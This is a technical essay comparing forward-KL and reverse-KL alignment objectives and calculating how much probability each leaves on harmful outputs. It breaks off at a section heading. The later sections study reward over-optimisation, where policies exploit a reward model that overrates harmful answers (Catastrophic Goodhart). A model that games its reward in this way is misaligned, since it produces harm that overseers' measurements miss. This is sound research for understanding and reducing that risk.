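# Does mass-covering alignment leave probability on harmful outputs?

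## The two objectives and the probability of a harmful output

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that already predicts text well so that it gives answers people want and avoids harmful ones. They mostly do this in one of two ways. In likelihood training, they collect good outputs and train the model to make them more probable, often giving better outputs more weight. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a reward function scores them, and training shifts probability towards those with high scores. Both methods in effect fit the model to a target distribution, an ideal assignment of probabilities to outputs, but they measure the distance to it differently. Likelihood training reduces the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, called mass-covering. Reinforcement learning, in its usual form with a penalty for drifting from the original model, reduces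 the reverse KL divergence, called mode-seeking.

The labels suggest that a model covering its whole target may also leave probability on harmful outputs, while a model that concentrates on the best outputs may drop the harmful ones but lose variety. Checking this requires exact definitions, and some of them conflict with what the labels imply.

### A model as a distribution over outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed prompt, the model is therefore a probability distribution over whole outputs, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats it as one. The model in training is called the policy, and π(y) is the probability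 it gives to output y. The reference model is the model before alignment training, and π₀(y) is the probability it gives to y.

The harmful set H contains the outputs to that prompt that count as harmful. Someone has to draw its boundary: a human rater, a classifier, or, in experiments on mathematics, a program that rejects wrong proofs. The residual harmful probability is the total that the policy still gives to the set:

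π(H) = Σ π(y), summed over all y in H.

The probability of a harmful output, π(H), never reaches zero. The final step of a standard language model, the softmax function, gives every token a positive probability, so every possible text has a positive probability too, as Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) note in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. The practical risk depends on how large π(H) is. At π(H) = 1/10,000, a user who asks once will almost certainly not see a harmful output, but 10,000 independent draws have about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

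Training also needs a target, p. Putting everything on the highest-scoring output is a poor choice, although it is what maximising reward alone leads to: a model that gives one answer for ever. The usual targets therefore keep the variety of the reference model and correct it. The filtered target removes every rejected output and rescales the rest, so that the accepted outputs keep their relative odds. The tilted target reweights instead of removing:

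p(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here r(y) is the reward, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and β is a positive number, with smaller values giving the reward more weight. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted target approaches the filtered one as β goes to zero.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, a safe one with reward 1 and a harmful one with reward 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If β = 0.417, then exp(1/β) = 11, so the safe output has weight 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 and the harmful one has weight 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the tilted target is 99% safe and 1% harmful.

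### Two directions of one divergence

A KL divergence is an average log-ratio between two distributions. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and it depends on which of the two does the averaging:

Forward KL: KL(p||π) = Σ p(y) · log[p(y)/π(y)]

Reverse KL: KL(π||p) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/p(y)]

Forward KL averages over the target, so it is large when the policy gives little probability to outputs the target contains. Reverse KL averages over the policy instead, and is large when the policy puts probability where the target does not. *FlowCPO* (2026), a paper on another class of generative model, points out that because of this averaging, parts of the target that the policy rarely samples contribute little to the error under reverse KL.

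The table shows both measures, calculated with natural logarithms, for three policies in the toy case. The last column gives the average reward minus β times KL(π||π₀), which reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises.

| Policy | Harmful output | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, untrained | 10% | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.900 |
| Tilted target | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.960 |
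| Policy that overshoots | 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.957 |

Both directions of KL penalize the untrained model's tenfold excess of harm more than they penalize the overshooting policy. The untrained model's divergence from the target is 21 times the overshooting policy's under reverse KL and 5 times under forward KL. The overshooting policy is the safest of the three, but both directions still penalize it for having less harm than the target, which contains 1%.

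The familiar labels for the two objectives come from extreme cases. Forward KL grows without limit if the target gives an output some probability and the policy's probability for that output approaches zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the mass-covering property from this: the fitted model must keep some probability everywhere the data has any. Reverse KL is infinite if the policy gives probability to an output that the target rules out, so policies fitted with reverse KL concentrate where the target probability is high. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) defines mass-covering in terms of support, the set of outputs with probability above zero. Under this definition, the support of the learned distribution contains that of the demonstrations. This is already true of a softmax model before training, because it gives every output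 some probability, so we still need to explain how much probability each output gets.

Kruszewski and colleagues give an example in which forward KL favors the policy that puts the most probability on a rejected output. A checker rejects the second of three outputs, and the filtered target is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Forward KL is 0.42 for a policy of (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), 0.57 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and 1.67 for (0.01, 0.1, 0.89). The first policy scores best, although it puts 34% on the rejected output and the other two put 10%. Reverse KL is infinite for all three, so the comparison uses α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α near 0 to reverse KL at α near 1. At α = 0.99 the first policy scores worst, with a divergence of 34.1 against 10.3 and 10.6 for the other two.

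A policy of (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) has a forward KL of only 0.11, lower than the other three policies, so forward KL does not favour rejected outputs. The lopsided policies score badly because they put too little probability on one of the accepted outputs, and forward KL weighs that shortfall against the probability on the rejected output. This trade-off arises only if the policy cannot both spread probability evenly over the accepted outputs and keep it low on the rejected one. Go and colleagues make the general point that if some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the target exactly, every divergence has its minimum there, and that the direction affects the final answer only under misspecification, when no setting reproduces the target.

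Even then, the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe tendencies. In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks by minimizing reverse KL. The curve stretched across both peaks and the valley between them, as mass-covering is supposed to do, although on the textbook account reverse KL should make it settle on one peak.

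### Why penalised reward is a reverse-KL fit

The link between reinforcement learning and reverse KL is an identity, which Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove in a few lines. Start from the objective, with E_π for an average over outputs drawn from the policy:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π||π₀) = E_π[ r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ].

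Now write out the reverse KL from the policy to the tilted target. The logarithm of the target is log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z, and substituting it gives

KL(π||p) = E_π[ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β ] + log Z.

The bracket is the bracket in J(π) divided by −β. Therefore

KL(π||p) = log Z − J(π)/β.

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. Any change to the policy that raises J therefore lowers the reverse KL by a proportional amount, and the policy that maximises J also minimises the reverse KL. This is true even when the parameters cannot express the target, because the identity holds for every policy. In the table, the untrained model's penalised reward is 0.060 below the best, which is 0.417 × 0.144.

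The objective is higher at 1% harm than at 0.1%, so a perfect optimiser that started from the safer policy would make harmful outputs more likely. This happens because, at this β, reducing harm from 1% to 0.1% increases the penalty for leaving the reference model by more than it increases the reward, not because the objective is mode-seeking.

### Why weighted likelihood is a forward-KL fit

The same target has a likelihood version. Split the forward KL into two parts:

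KL(p||π) = Σ p(y) · log p(y) − Σ p(y) · log π(y).

The policy appears only in the second part, so minimising forward KL means maximising Σ p(y) · log π(y), the average log-likelihood of outputs drawn from the target. Nobody can draw from the tilted target directly, but its definition turns the sum into an average over the reference model:

Σ p(y) · log π(y) = (1/Z) · E_π₀[ exp(r(y)/β) · log π(y) ].

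We can then train the model by maximum likelihood on outputs sampled from the reference model, each weighted by exp(r(y)/β). Korbak and colleagues give the gradient of forward KL for any target known up to its normalizing constant Z, which includes the tilted target.

In the toy case, a hundred reference samples contain about 90 safe outputs with weight 11 and 10 harmful ones with weight 1. The weighted counts are 990 and 10, so maximum likelihood assigns 99% probability to safe outputs and 1% to harmful ones. Penalised reward has the same target distribution, with the same probability of harm. But maximum likelihood gives the harmful samples positive weight, treating them as examples to imitate, and their probability falls only because the safe samples have more weight.

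Another choice of weight changes the target. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) train models to ask clarifying questions and multiply each log-likelihood by the reward itself. The implied target is proportional to π₀(y) · r(y), which gives the harmful output in the toy case zero probability. This difference comes from weighting by r instead of exp(r/β), with the direction of the KL unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues also show that, because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u, the weighted log-likelihood plus a constant is a lower bound on the expected reward when rewards are non-negative. The bound is exact at the reference model and loosens as the policy moves away. In a variant, they subtract the average reward first, which makes some weights negative. The loss is then no longer a forward-KL fit, since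 no distribution has negative probabilities.

### Sorting the methods

| Method | Where the training outputs come from | Target | Fitting divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Human or model demonstrations | The demonstrators' distribution | Forward |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Reference model, rejected outputs removed | Filtered | Forward |
| Reward-weighted regression with exp(r/β) | Reference model | Tilted | Forward |
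| Distributional policy gradient | Usually the current policy | Any target known up to Z | Forward |
| REINFORCE, PPO or GRPO with a KL penalty | Current policy | Tilted | Reverse |

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) show in *InverseRLignment* that the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning is the forward KL from the demonstrations to the policy. They explain that the reverse KL is harder to use because it requires the probability that the demonstrator would have written an output generated by the model, which is unknown. They therefore train a second network to tell demonstrations from model outputs, and use its outputs to work out the ratio between the demonstrator's and the model's probabilities.

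Distributional policy gradient is a forward-KL method, although it resembles reinforcement learning. It trains on samples from the current policy π (on-policy sampling) and multiplies each update by p(y)/π(y) to correct for not sampling from the target p. On-policy sampling therefore does not imply reverse KL, though the two usually occur together. Kruszewski and colleagues show that distributional policy gradient becomes filtered fine-tuning when the target is filtered and the samples come from the reference model. In practice, filtered fine-tuning differs by using a fixed pool of samples, which it can overfit, and by discarding many samples when the reference model is often wrong.

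REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient rule, samples an output and raises its log-probability in proportion to its reward. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does the same and compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs sampled from the same prompt. With the KL penalty in place, all three methods aim to maximise the penalised reward, which is exactly equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to the tilted target. PPO and GRPO follow the gradient of this objective only approximately because they limit each update.

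Some developers set β to zero, which removes the penalty. The tilted target then no longer exists, and the objective becomes plain reward maximisation, with no term that preserves variety. Reverse KL to the filtered target is infinite for any softmax policy, so Go and colleagues had to leave reverse KL out of their experiments with that target.

### Why DPO appears on both sides

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and needs no separate reward model. Its derivation begins with the penalised reward. Solving the tilted target for the reward gives

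r(y) = β · log(p(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z.

DPO replaces p with the policy and trains it so that the resulting rewards predict which output in each pair people chose. The term with Z is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. The derivation uses the penalty KL(π||π₀), which is why Omura and colleagues describe DPO as regularised by reverse KL.

In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead analyse the loss. They generalise it from a pair to K outputs sampled from the reference model, and replace the single winner with labels proportional to exp(r/β). They prove that as K tends to infinity, the gradient of this loss becomes the gradient of the forward KL from the tilted target to the policy. The weights are the same as in the likelihood derivation above. The loss also has a normalising term, the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the sampled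 outputs, but this average approaches 1 for any policy as K grows, so the term drops out and leaves weighted likelihood.

Ordinary DPO uses K = 2, so the normalising term does not drop out. DPO also directly lowers the probability of the rejected output, and no update in a weighted-likelihood fit does this. The theorem therefore gives only weak reason to expect DPO to behave like a mass-covering method on harmful outputs. Ji and colleagues do plot a DPO policy that gave too much probability to outputs in the reference model's long tail, but only for one prompt in a film-review task, with 256 samples.

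Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, also call DPO a forward-KL method, but in another sense. Their divergence runs from the recorded preferences to the preferences that the policy implies, so it concerns which output wins a comparison, not how probable the outputs are. In their account, reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same forward-KL step to fit the reward model, then a reverse-KL step to train the policy. They prove that both methods reach the same policy under idealised conditions, chiefly that reward models and policies can express the same functions and that the best policy is among the policies considered.

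### The fitting divergence and the regulariser

Much of the confusion over DPO comes from using one term for two divergences. Training reduces the fitting divergence, which is between the policy and the target. The regulariser penalises divergence between the policy and the reference model, and helps determine the target. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback uses reverse KL for both, which hides the distinction. Swamy and colleagues write a general objective that combines a forward KL to the data with a reverse-KL penalty.

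Papers that compare "forward and reverse KL" often compare them as regularisers. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tests both directions as penalties towards the reference model in mathematical reasoning and finds reverse KL better, probably because the forward penalty keeps the outputs more random than the task needs. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) finds forward KL clearly better when the penalty is towards a stand-in distribution built from the current policy. Neither result shows how fitting a model to a target with forward KL affects the probability of harmful outputs.

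The direction of the regulariser's KL penalty affects the probability of a harmful output by changing the target policy. If the penalty in the toy case is KL(π₀||π) instead of KL(π||π₀), with the same reward and β, the optimal policy is π(y) = β · π₀(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy now depends on the reward through a fraction instead of an exponential, and the harmful output keeps a probability of 3% instead of 1%. Someone who took "forward KL" to mean the fitting divergence would wrongly attribute this probability to the fit, when the optimal policy itself assigns it.

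### Where residual harm can come from

Korbak, Perez and Buckley distinguish two ways alignment training can fail. The target may not express what people want, or the policy may not reach the target. In the toy case, the target itself gives harmful outputs a probability of 1%. That probability comes from the reference model, the reward and β, and a policy that fits the target perfectly reproduces it under either divergence. An imperfect fit can add to it, either because the policy's parameters cannot express the target or because training stopped early, and here the direction of the KL can make a difference.

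The formulas also average over every possible output, while training uses a finite sample. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in a hundred million and training draws a million samples for that prompt from the current policy. The chance that the output appears is about 1%. If it does not appear, no update contains a term for it, however large its penalty under the reverse KL formula. Sampling from the reference model has the same problem when that model seldom produces the output, and filtered fine-tuning discards the harmful outputs it finds. The probability of an output that is never sampled can still fall, but only as a side effect of updates on other outputs.

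## Proofs about the target: how much harm the ideal solution keeps

If training succeeds completely, the policy equals its target, and the direction of the fit makes no difference. The probability left on harmful outputs is then p(H), the probability that the target assigns to them. Anyone who knows the reference model, the reward, β and the regulariser can calculate p(H) without training a model.

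### The odds of harm in the tilted target

Divide the tilted target's probability for one output by its probability for another, and Z cancels:

p(a)/p(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

If all safe outputs earn the same reward and all harmful outputs earn Δ less, the two groups obey the same rule:

p(H)/(1 − p(H)) = [π₀(H)/(1 − π₀(H))] · exp(−Δ/β)

The tilted target multiplies the reference model's odds of harm by exp(−Δ/β), which shrinks fast as β falls but never reaches zero. If the reference model has 10% harm (odds of 1 to 9) and the reward gap Δ is 1, then at β = 0.5 the factor is exp(−2) = 0.135, the odds fall to 0.0150, and about 1.5% harm remains. At β = 0.1 the factor is exp(−10) = 0.0000454, and about 0.0005% remains, or one output in 200,000. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this exponential form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical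 physics and to work on control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007).

For a pass-or-fail reward, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives closed formulas. Write A for the probability that the reference model produces an accepted output, and μ for the same probability under the target. Then

μ = A · exp(1/β) / [1 − A + A · exp(1/β)]

1/β = log[μ/(1 − μ)] + log[(1 − A)/A]

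KL(p||π₀) = μ · log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) · log[(1 − μ)/(1 − A)]

A developer can pick a tolerable rate of harm and use the second formula to solve for β. In the example, limiting harmful outputs to one in a million requires β ≈ 0.086. Dymetman recommends choosing μ in this way because the same β has very different effects on different reference models. A target that passes 90% of the time needs β = 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time.

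The same problem arises between prompts, because developers usually train on all of them with the same β. At β = 0.1, if the reference model responds harmfully to a prompt 99% of the time, the target still does so 0.45% of the time. That is nearly 900 times the target's rate for the prompt to which the reference model responds harmfully 10% of the time. If a user finds a wording that raises the reference model's odds of harm, the target's odds rise by the same factor, as long as the rewards stay the same.

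The third formula gives the divergence from the reference model needed to reduce harm. Cutting harm from 10% to 1.5% takes a divergence of 0.061, and removing it altogether would take −log 0.9, or 0.105. Under the usual penalty, then, removing the remaining 1.5% would take little extra divergence.

### The filtered target as a limit

Kruszewski and colleagues showed that the tilted target for a pass-or-fail reward approaches the filtered target as β goes to zero. Dymetman calculates how far apart the two are. Their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs, is exactly p(H). The forward KL from the filtered to the tilted target is −log(1 − p(H)), which is 0.015 at β = 0.5 and also goes to zero as β does. The reverse KL is infinite for every positive β, as it is for any softmax policy.

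Taking the limit gives a different result from setting β to zero at the outset, when every distribution over accepted outputs earns the same maximum reward of 1. A small penalty breaks the tie. For any distribution q that contains only accepted outputs,

KL(q||π₀) = KL(q||filtered target) + log(1/A),

so the filtered target is the fully accepted distribution closest to the reference model. Dymetman also built a toy model too simple to represent the filtered target, and it collapsed onto a single accepted output as β shrank, but that is a failure of the fit.

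With a graded reward, the limit is less attractive. Dymetman shows that the tilted target then approaches the reference model restricted to the highest-reward outputs, so acceptable outputs that score slightly below the maximum disappear along with the harmful ones.

### A penalty in the other direction

With the penalty KL(π₀||π) in place of KL(π||π₀), the optimum depends on the reward through a fraction. This follows from setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y) equal to a common constant Λ, which enforces that the probabilities sum to one:

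r(y) + β · π₀(y)/π(y) = Λ, so π(y) = β · π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues prove in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that this is the optimum and that, for each β, exactly one Λ above the highest reward works. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) presents this optimum alongside the tilted target and credits it to Wang and colleagues (2024).

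In the example, safe outputs have reward 1 and harmful ones have reward 0, so Λ must satisfy 0.9β/(Λ − 1) + 0.1β/Λ = 1. At β = 0.5, Λ is 1.4659, so safe outputs get 0.45/0.4659 = 96.6% of the probability and harmful ones get 0.05/1.4659 = 3.4%. At β = 0.1, Λ is 1.0908, and harmful outputs get 0.01/1.0908 = 0.92%.

| β | Harm with the reverse penalty | Harm with the forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
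| 0.5 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.92% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴³% | 0.099% |

For small β, Λ is close to the highest reward, and the harm is close to β · π₀(H)/Δ. The harm therefore falls in proportion to β instead of exponentially. Reducing it to one in a million requires β ≈ 0.00001 with the forward penalty, about 8,600 times smaller than with the reverse penalty.

The gap comes from how each penalty behaves as an output's probability goes to zero. The reverse penalty contains the term π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)], which goes to zero as π(y) does, so removing an output adds only a finite penalty. The forward penalty contains π₀(y) · log[π₀(y)/π(y)], which grows without limit, so the ideal solution keeps some probability on every output the reference model can produce, including harmful ones. This is literally mass-covering, but the mass it covers is the reference model's. GX-Chen and colleagues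 also prove that training with the forward penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward.

Some developers use the forward penalty without intending to. GRPO estimates its penalty from the tokens it samples, and Zhang and Ba (2026) explain in *EMA Policy Gradient* that the usual estimator, K3, has the average value of the reverse KL but the gradient of the forward KL. Training follows the gradient, so the equivalence between penalised reward and a reverse-KL fit does not hold for GRPO with this estimator. GRPO also applies the penalty token by token, so the formula for whole outputs is exact only for one-token answers and a rough guide for longer ones.

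### Diversity in the same targets

The formula that compares a safe output with a harmful one also applies to two good outputs. If both have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their odds are the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. If the reference model writes one correct proof a thousand times less often than another, that proof stays a thousand times rarer. The forward-regularised optimum also preserves these odds, because Λ − r(y) is the same for both outputs.

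Unequal rewards have a much larger effect. If the reference model is equally likely to write two outputs whose rewards differ by 0.1, the tilted target at β = 0.001, a common setting, makes the better output exp(100) times as likely as the other, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times. If these are the only two outputs, the forward-regularised optimum makes the better one about 200 times as likely, which still gives it 99.5% of the probability.

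GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from these two cases that, with either regulariser, standard settings often specify a target concentrated on one high-reward region. With graded rewards and a small β, the highest-scoring region gets nearly all the probability. With equal rewards, the region that the reference model already prefers remains more probable. Even a perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would produce the same lack of variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how training narrows the range of strategies a model uses, also argues that neither direction of the penalty preserves that range.

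Between the extremes, β settles a contest between reward and prior probability. Two outputs are equally probable in the tilted target when

β = [r(b) − r(a)] / [log π₀(a) − log π₀(b)].

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One good region had reward 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and another had reward 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132, and in the simulation the higher-reward region became more likely than the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The same formula applies to a refusal and a harmful answer. If the harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely as the refusal under the reference model and the refusal's reward is higher by 1, the refusal becomes more likely only below β = 0.145.

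### Changing the reward to change the target

If the target is the problem, one remedy is to construct a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by rescaling rewards, in a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). They choose a threshold for a good output, and among the good outputs they pick as an anchor, z, the one that the reference model finds most probable. Outputs below the threshold keep their reward. Every good output y gets a new one:

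r(z) + β · [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

The bonus is larger for outputs that the reference model rarely produces, by exactly the amount that cancels their low prior probability. The weight π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β) is therefore the same for every good output, so all good outputs are equally probable in the new tilted target.

MARA also reduces recognised harm a little. Suppose the 90% of safe probability in the example is split between one output with 80% and another with 10%. MARA raises the second output's weight to match the first's, which increases the total safe weight from 0.9 to 1.6. At β = 0.5, the harm then falls from 1.5% to 0.8%.

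In their first experiment with a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. They repeated the training with several values of β and random seeds. With ordinary rewards, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the model had preferred from the start. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and still got the format right. The result held for both directions of the penalty.

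The theory explains only part of this collapse. Both answers earn the same reward, so the ideal target keeps the reference model's mixture of ones and twos. A run that ends with only twos has departed from that target. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training without a penalty and attributes the concentration to the way updates accumulate, since a pass-or-fail reward gives all fully correct policies the same score.

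In the second experiment, which had no checker, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts against a reward model. They then evaluated it on creative questions with a second reward model not used in training. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, another policy-gradient method. The table gives their averages. "Distinct answers" counts the answers that differ in substance, and semantic diversity measures how far apart they are in meaning.

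| Model | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward version of MARA did best on the second reward model and on distinct answers, but its lead over GRPO is a little under two standard errors on each. The standard errors are about 0.1 and 0.25, respectively. The reverse version's lead over GRPO is small enough to be noise. Every trained model had lower semantic diversity than the untrained one.

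The third experiment used chemical language models, which generate molecules as text. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method for drug design, in two tasks that reward molecules for binding to a target and being easy to synthesise. They counted the unique high-reward molecules found within a fixed budget, averaged over five runs. In the first task, the count rose from 6,569 to 6,834 at the lower quality threshold and from 1,614 to 1,796 at the higher one. In the second, it rose from 5,433 to 5,635 and from 1,098 to 1,235. The gains ranged from 4% to 12%, with no consistent change in the molecules' structural variety. None of the three experiments measured harmful outputs.

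*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a more radical change, dividing the reward for an outcome by the policy's current probability of that outcome. Without a penalty, probabilities then become proportional to rewards, and a KL penalty pulls the result part of the way back to the reference model. This preserves variety but is less safe than exponential weighting, because a harmful outcome with a tenth of a safe outcome's reward is still a tenth as likely as the safe one, and only a reward of zero removes it.

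### Harm that the reward model scores highly

So far, harmful outputs have always earned low rewards. In practice, the reward often comes from a model trained on human comparisons, and that model can overrate some harmful outputs, such as a dangerous answer in a helpful tone. We can split the 10% of harm in the example into 9% that the reward model scores correctly, with reward 0, and 1% that it overrates, with reward 1.2. Safe outputs still earn 1. The table shows the total harm in the target under each regulariser.

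| β | Total harm, reverse penalty | Total harm, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 78% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 91% |

Lowering β at first reduces the total probability of harm, because the recognised harm disappears. As β falls further, the overrated harm grows. At β = 0.02 it makes up almost all of the ideal policy's output, although 90% of the reference model's output was safe. A developer who lowers β to remove the last traces of harm depends entirely on the reward model ranking no harmful output at the top.

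The forward penalty does badly here at moderate values of β because it penalises taking probability away from outputs that are likely under the reference model, but does not directly penalise adding probability to outputs that are very unlikely under it. The label "mass-covering" obscures this asymmetry. Suppose the overrated output has a reference probability of one in a billion. At β = 0.1, its probability rises to about eight in a billion at the reverse-penalty optimum and to 54% at the forward-penalty optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the forward-penalty optimum can give probability even to outputs with a reference probability of zero if their reward exceeds all others. Training would have to discover such an output first, which may never happen.

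The other targets are no safer. If a checker wrongly accepts the 1% of disguised harm, the filtered target raises it to 1.1%, because it redistributes the rejected outputs' probability among the accepted ones. MARA raises it much further. If two safe outputs have probabilities of 80% and 10%, and the disguised harmful output has 1%, all three pass the threshold, so each gets a third at small β. MARA cannot distinguish a rare good answer from a rare mistake by the reward model. A target proportional to reward also gives the disguised output at least as much probability as a safe one.

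*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that, under the true reward, any policy's penalised reward falls short of the best achievable by β times the policy's reverse KL to the true reward's tilted target. In the example, with β = 0.1 and a true reward of 0 for all harm, the policy trained on the faulty reward falls short by 0.083 out of a possible 0.989. Better optimisation of the faulty reward would not reduce this shortfall, because the policy already matches that reward's target exactly.

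The table assumes a small, fixed error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies unbounded rewards whose distribution under the reference model is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Its main theorem is that for any reward level and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds that level on average while staying within the budget. The proof moves a probability of about c/t onto outputs that score above t. This raises the average score by about c, while the KL divergence from the reference model goes to zero as t grows. Such a policy barely differs from the reference model, so its probability of harm is almost the same, however high its measured reward. Z is infinite for these rewards, so the tilted target does not exist, but capping the reward restores it.

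Better reward models reduce the problem slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the tilted target directly by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt with scores from imperfect reward models. It grades the result with a "gold" reward that stands in for the truth. The best gain in gold reward grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. These gains are averages over pools of 8,192 responses, and a pool that small usually contains no examples of a harmful output with a probability of one in a million.

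## Proofs about the fit: how much harm each divergence tolerates

The harm calculated so far is the target's, and a policy that matched the target would have the same amount. Trained policies usually don't match it, either because of misspecification or because of what Dymetman calls an optimisation gap, where better parameters exist but training does not find them. In both cases, some divergence ε remains between policy and target, and short proofs show how much harm is possible for a given ε.

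### Why a softmax policy cannot match the filtered target

At each step, a language model computes a score z for every token, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each token's exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. Because exp(z) is positive for any finite z, no token gets a probability of exactly zero. A token that scores 13.8 below the top token is about a millionth as probable, and lowering its score by another 2.3 divides its probability by about ten, but only an infinite gap would make it zero. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that no fine-tuning method, including PPO and DPO, fully eliminates an output that the reference model could produce. The filtered target gives some outputs zero probability, so no softmax policy can match it exactly.

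Developers can also create true zeros by deleting a banned word from the candidates at each step and rescaling the rest. This enforces the ban but distorts the relative probabilities of the texts that remain. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the banned word is "malaria" and the opening is "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". The filtered target makes that opening rarer, because most of its natural continuations are gone. The masked model writes the opening as often as before and then completes it with other words. Suppose half of the reference model's texts begin with this opening and 90% of those go on to the banned word, while the other half never use it. The opening then begins 50% of texts under masking, compared with about 9% under the filtered target.

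Kim and colleagues prove that no general method avoids this distortion, assuming P ≠ NP (that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly). Under that assumption, some efficient reference model and efficient checker define a filtered target that no efficient autoregressive model can match. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and it counts as efficient if the time it needs for each token grows no faster than some power of the text's length.

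The proof uses 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to find true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The reference model generates a puzzle followed by proposed values, and the checker accepts the text if the values satisfy the conditions, which is quick to verify. The filtered target therefore gives a puzzle positive probability exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If an efficient autoregressive model matched that target, anyone could quickly decide whether a 3SAT puzzle has a solution by multiplying the probabilities the model gives the puzzle's tokens and checking whether the product is zero. No efficient method can do this for every puzzle if P ≠ NP.

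Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes that the assumption is still unproved. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption about 3SAT, the exponential-time hypothesis. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the new algorithm's running time, given in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), still grows faster than any polynomial.

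The theorem has limited implications for harm. A strict softmax cannot match a filtered target whether or not P = NP, so the result matters only for models that can set some probabilities to zero, for example by masking. Such a model can trivially reach zero harm by always giving the same accepted answer, but it cannot in general combine zero harm with the right proportions among accepted outputs. The theorem also doesn't limit how closely a policy can approximate the target, and an exact match is easy in some cases. If the rule only fixes how a text begins, the model can start from that opening and continue as usual. If the reference model is an n-gram model, which predicts each token from only the last few, a standard construction can ban or require a word exactly. Kim and colleagues know of no exact method for doing either with a neural language model.

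### Forward KL and the acceptance rate

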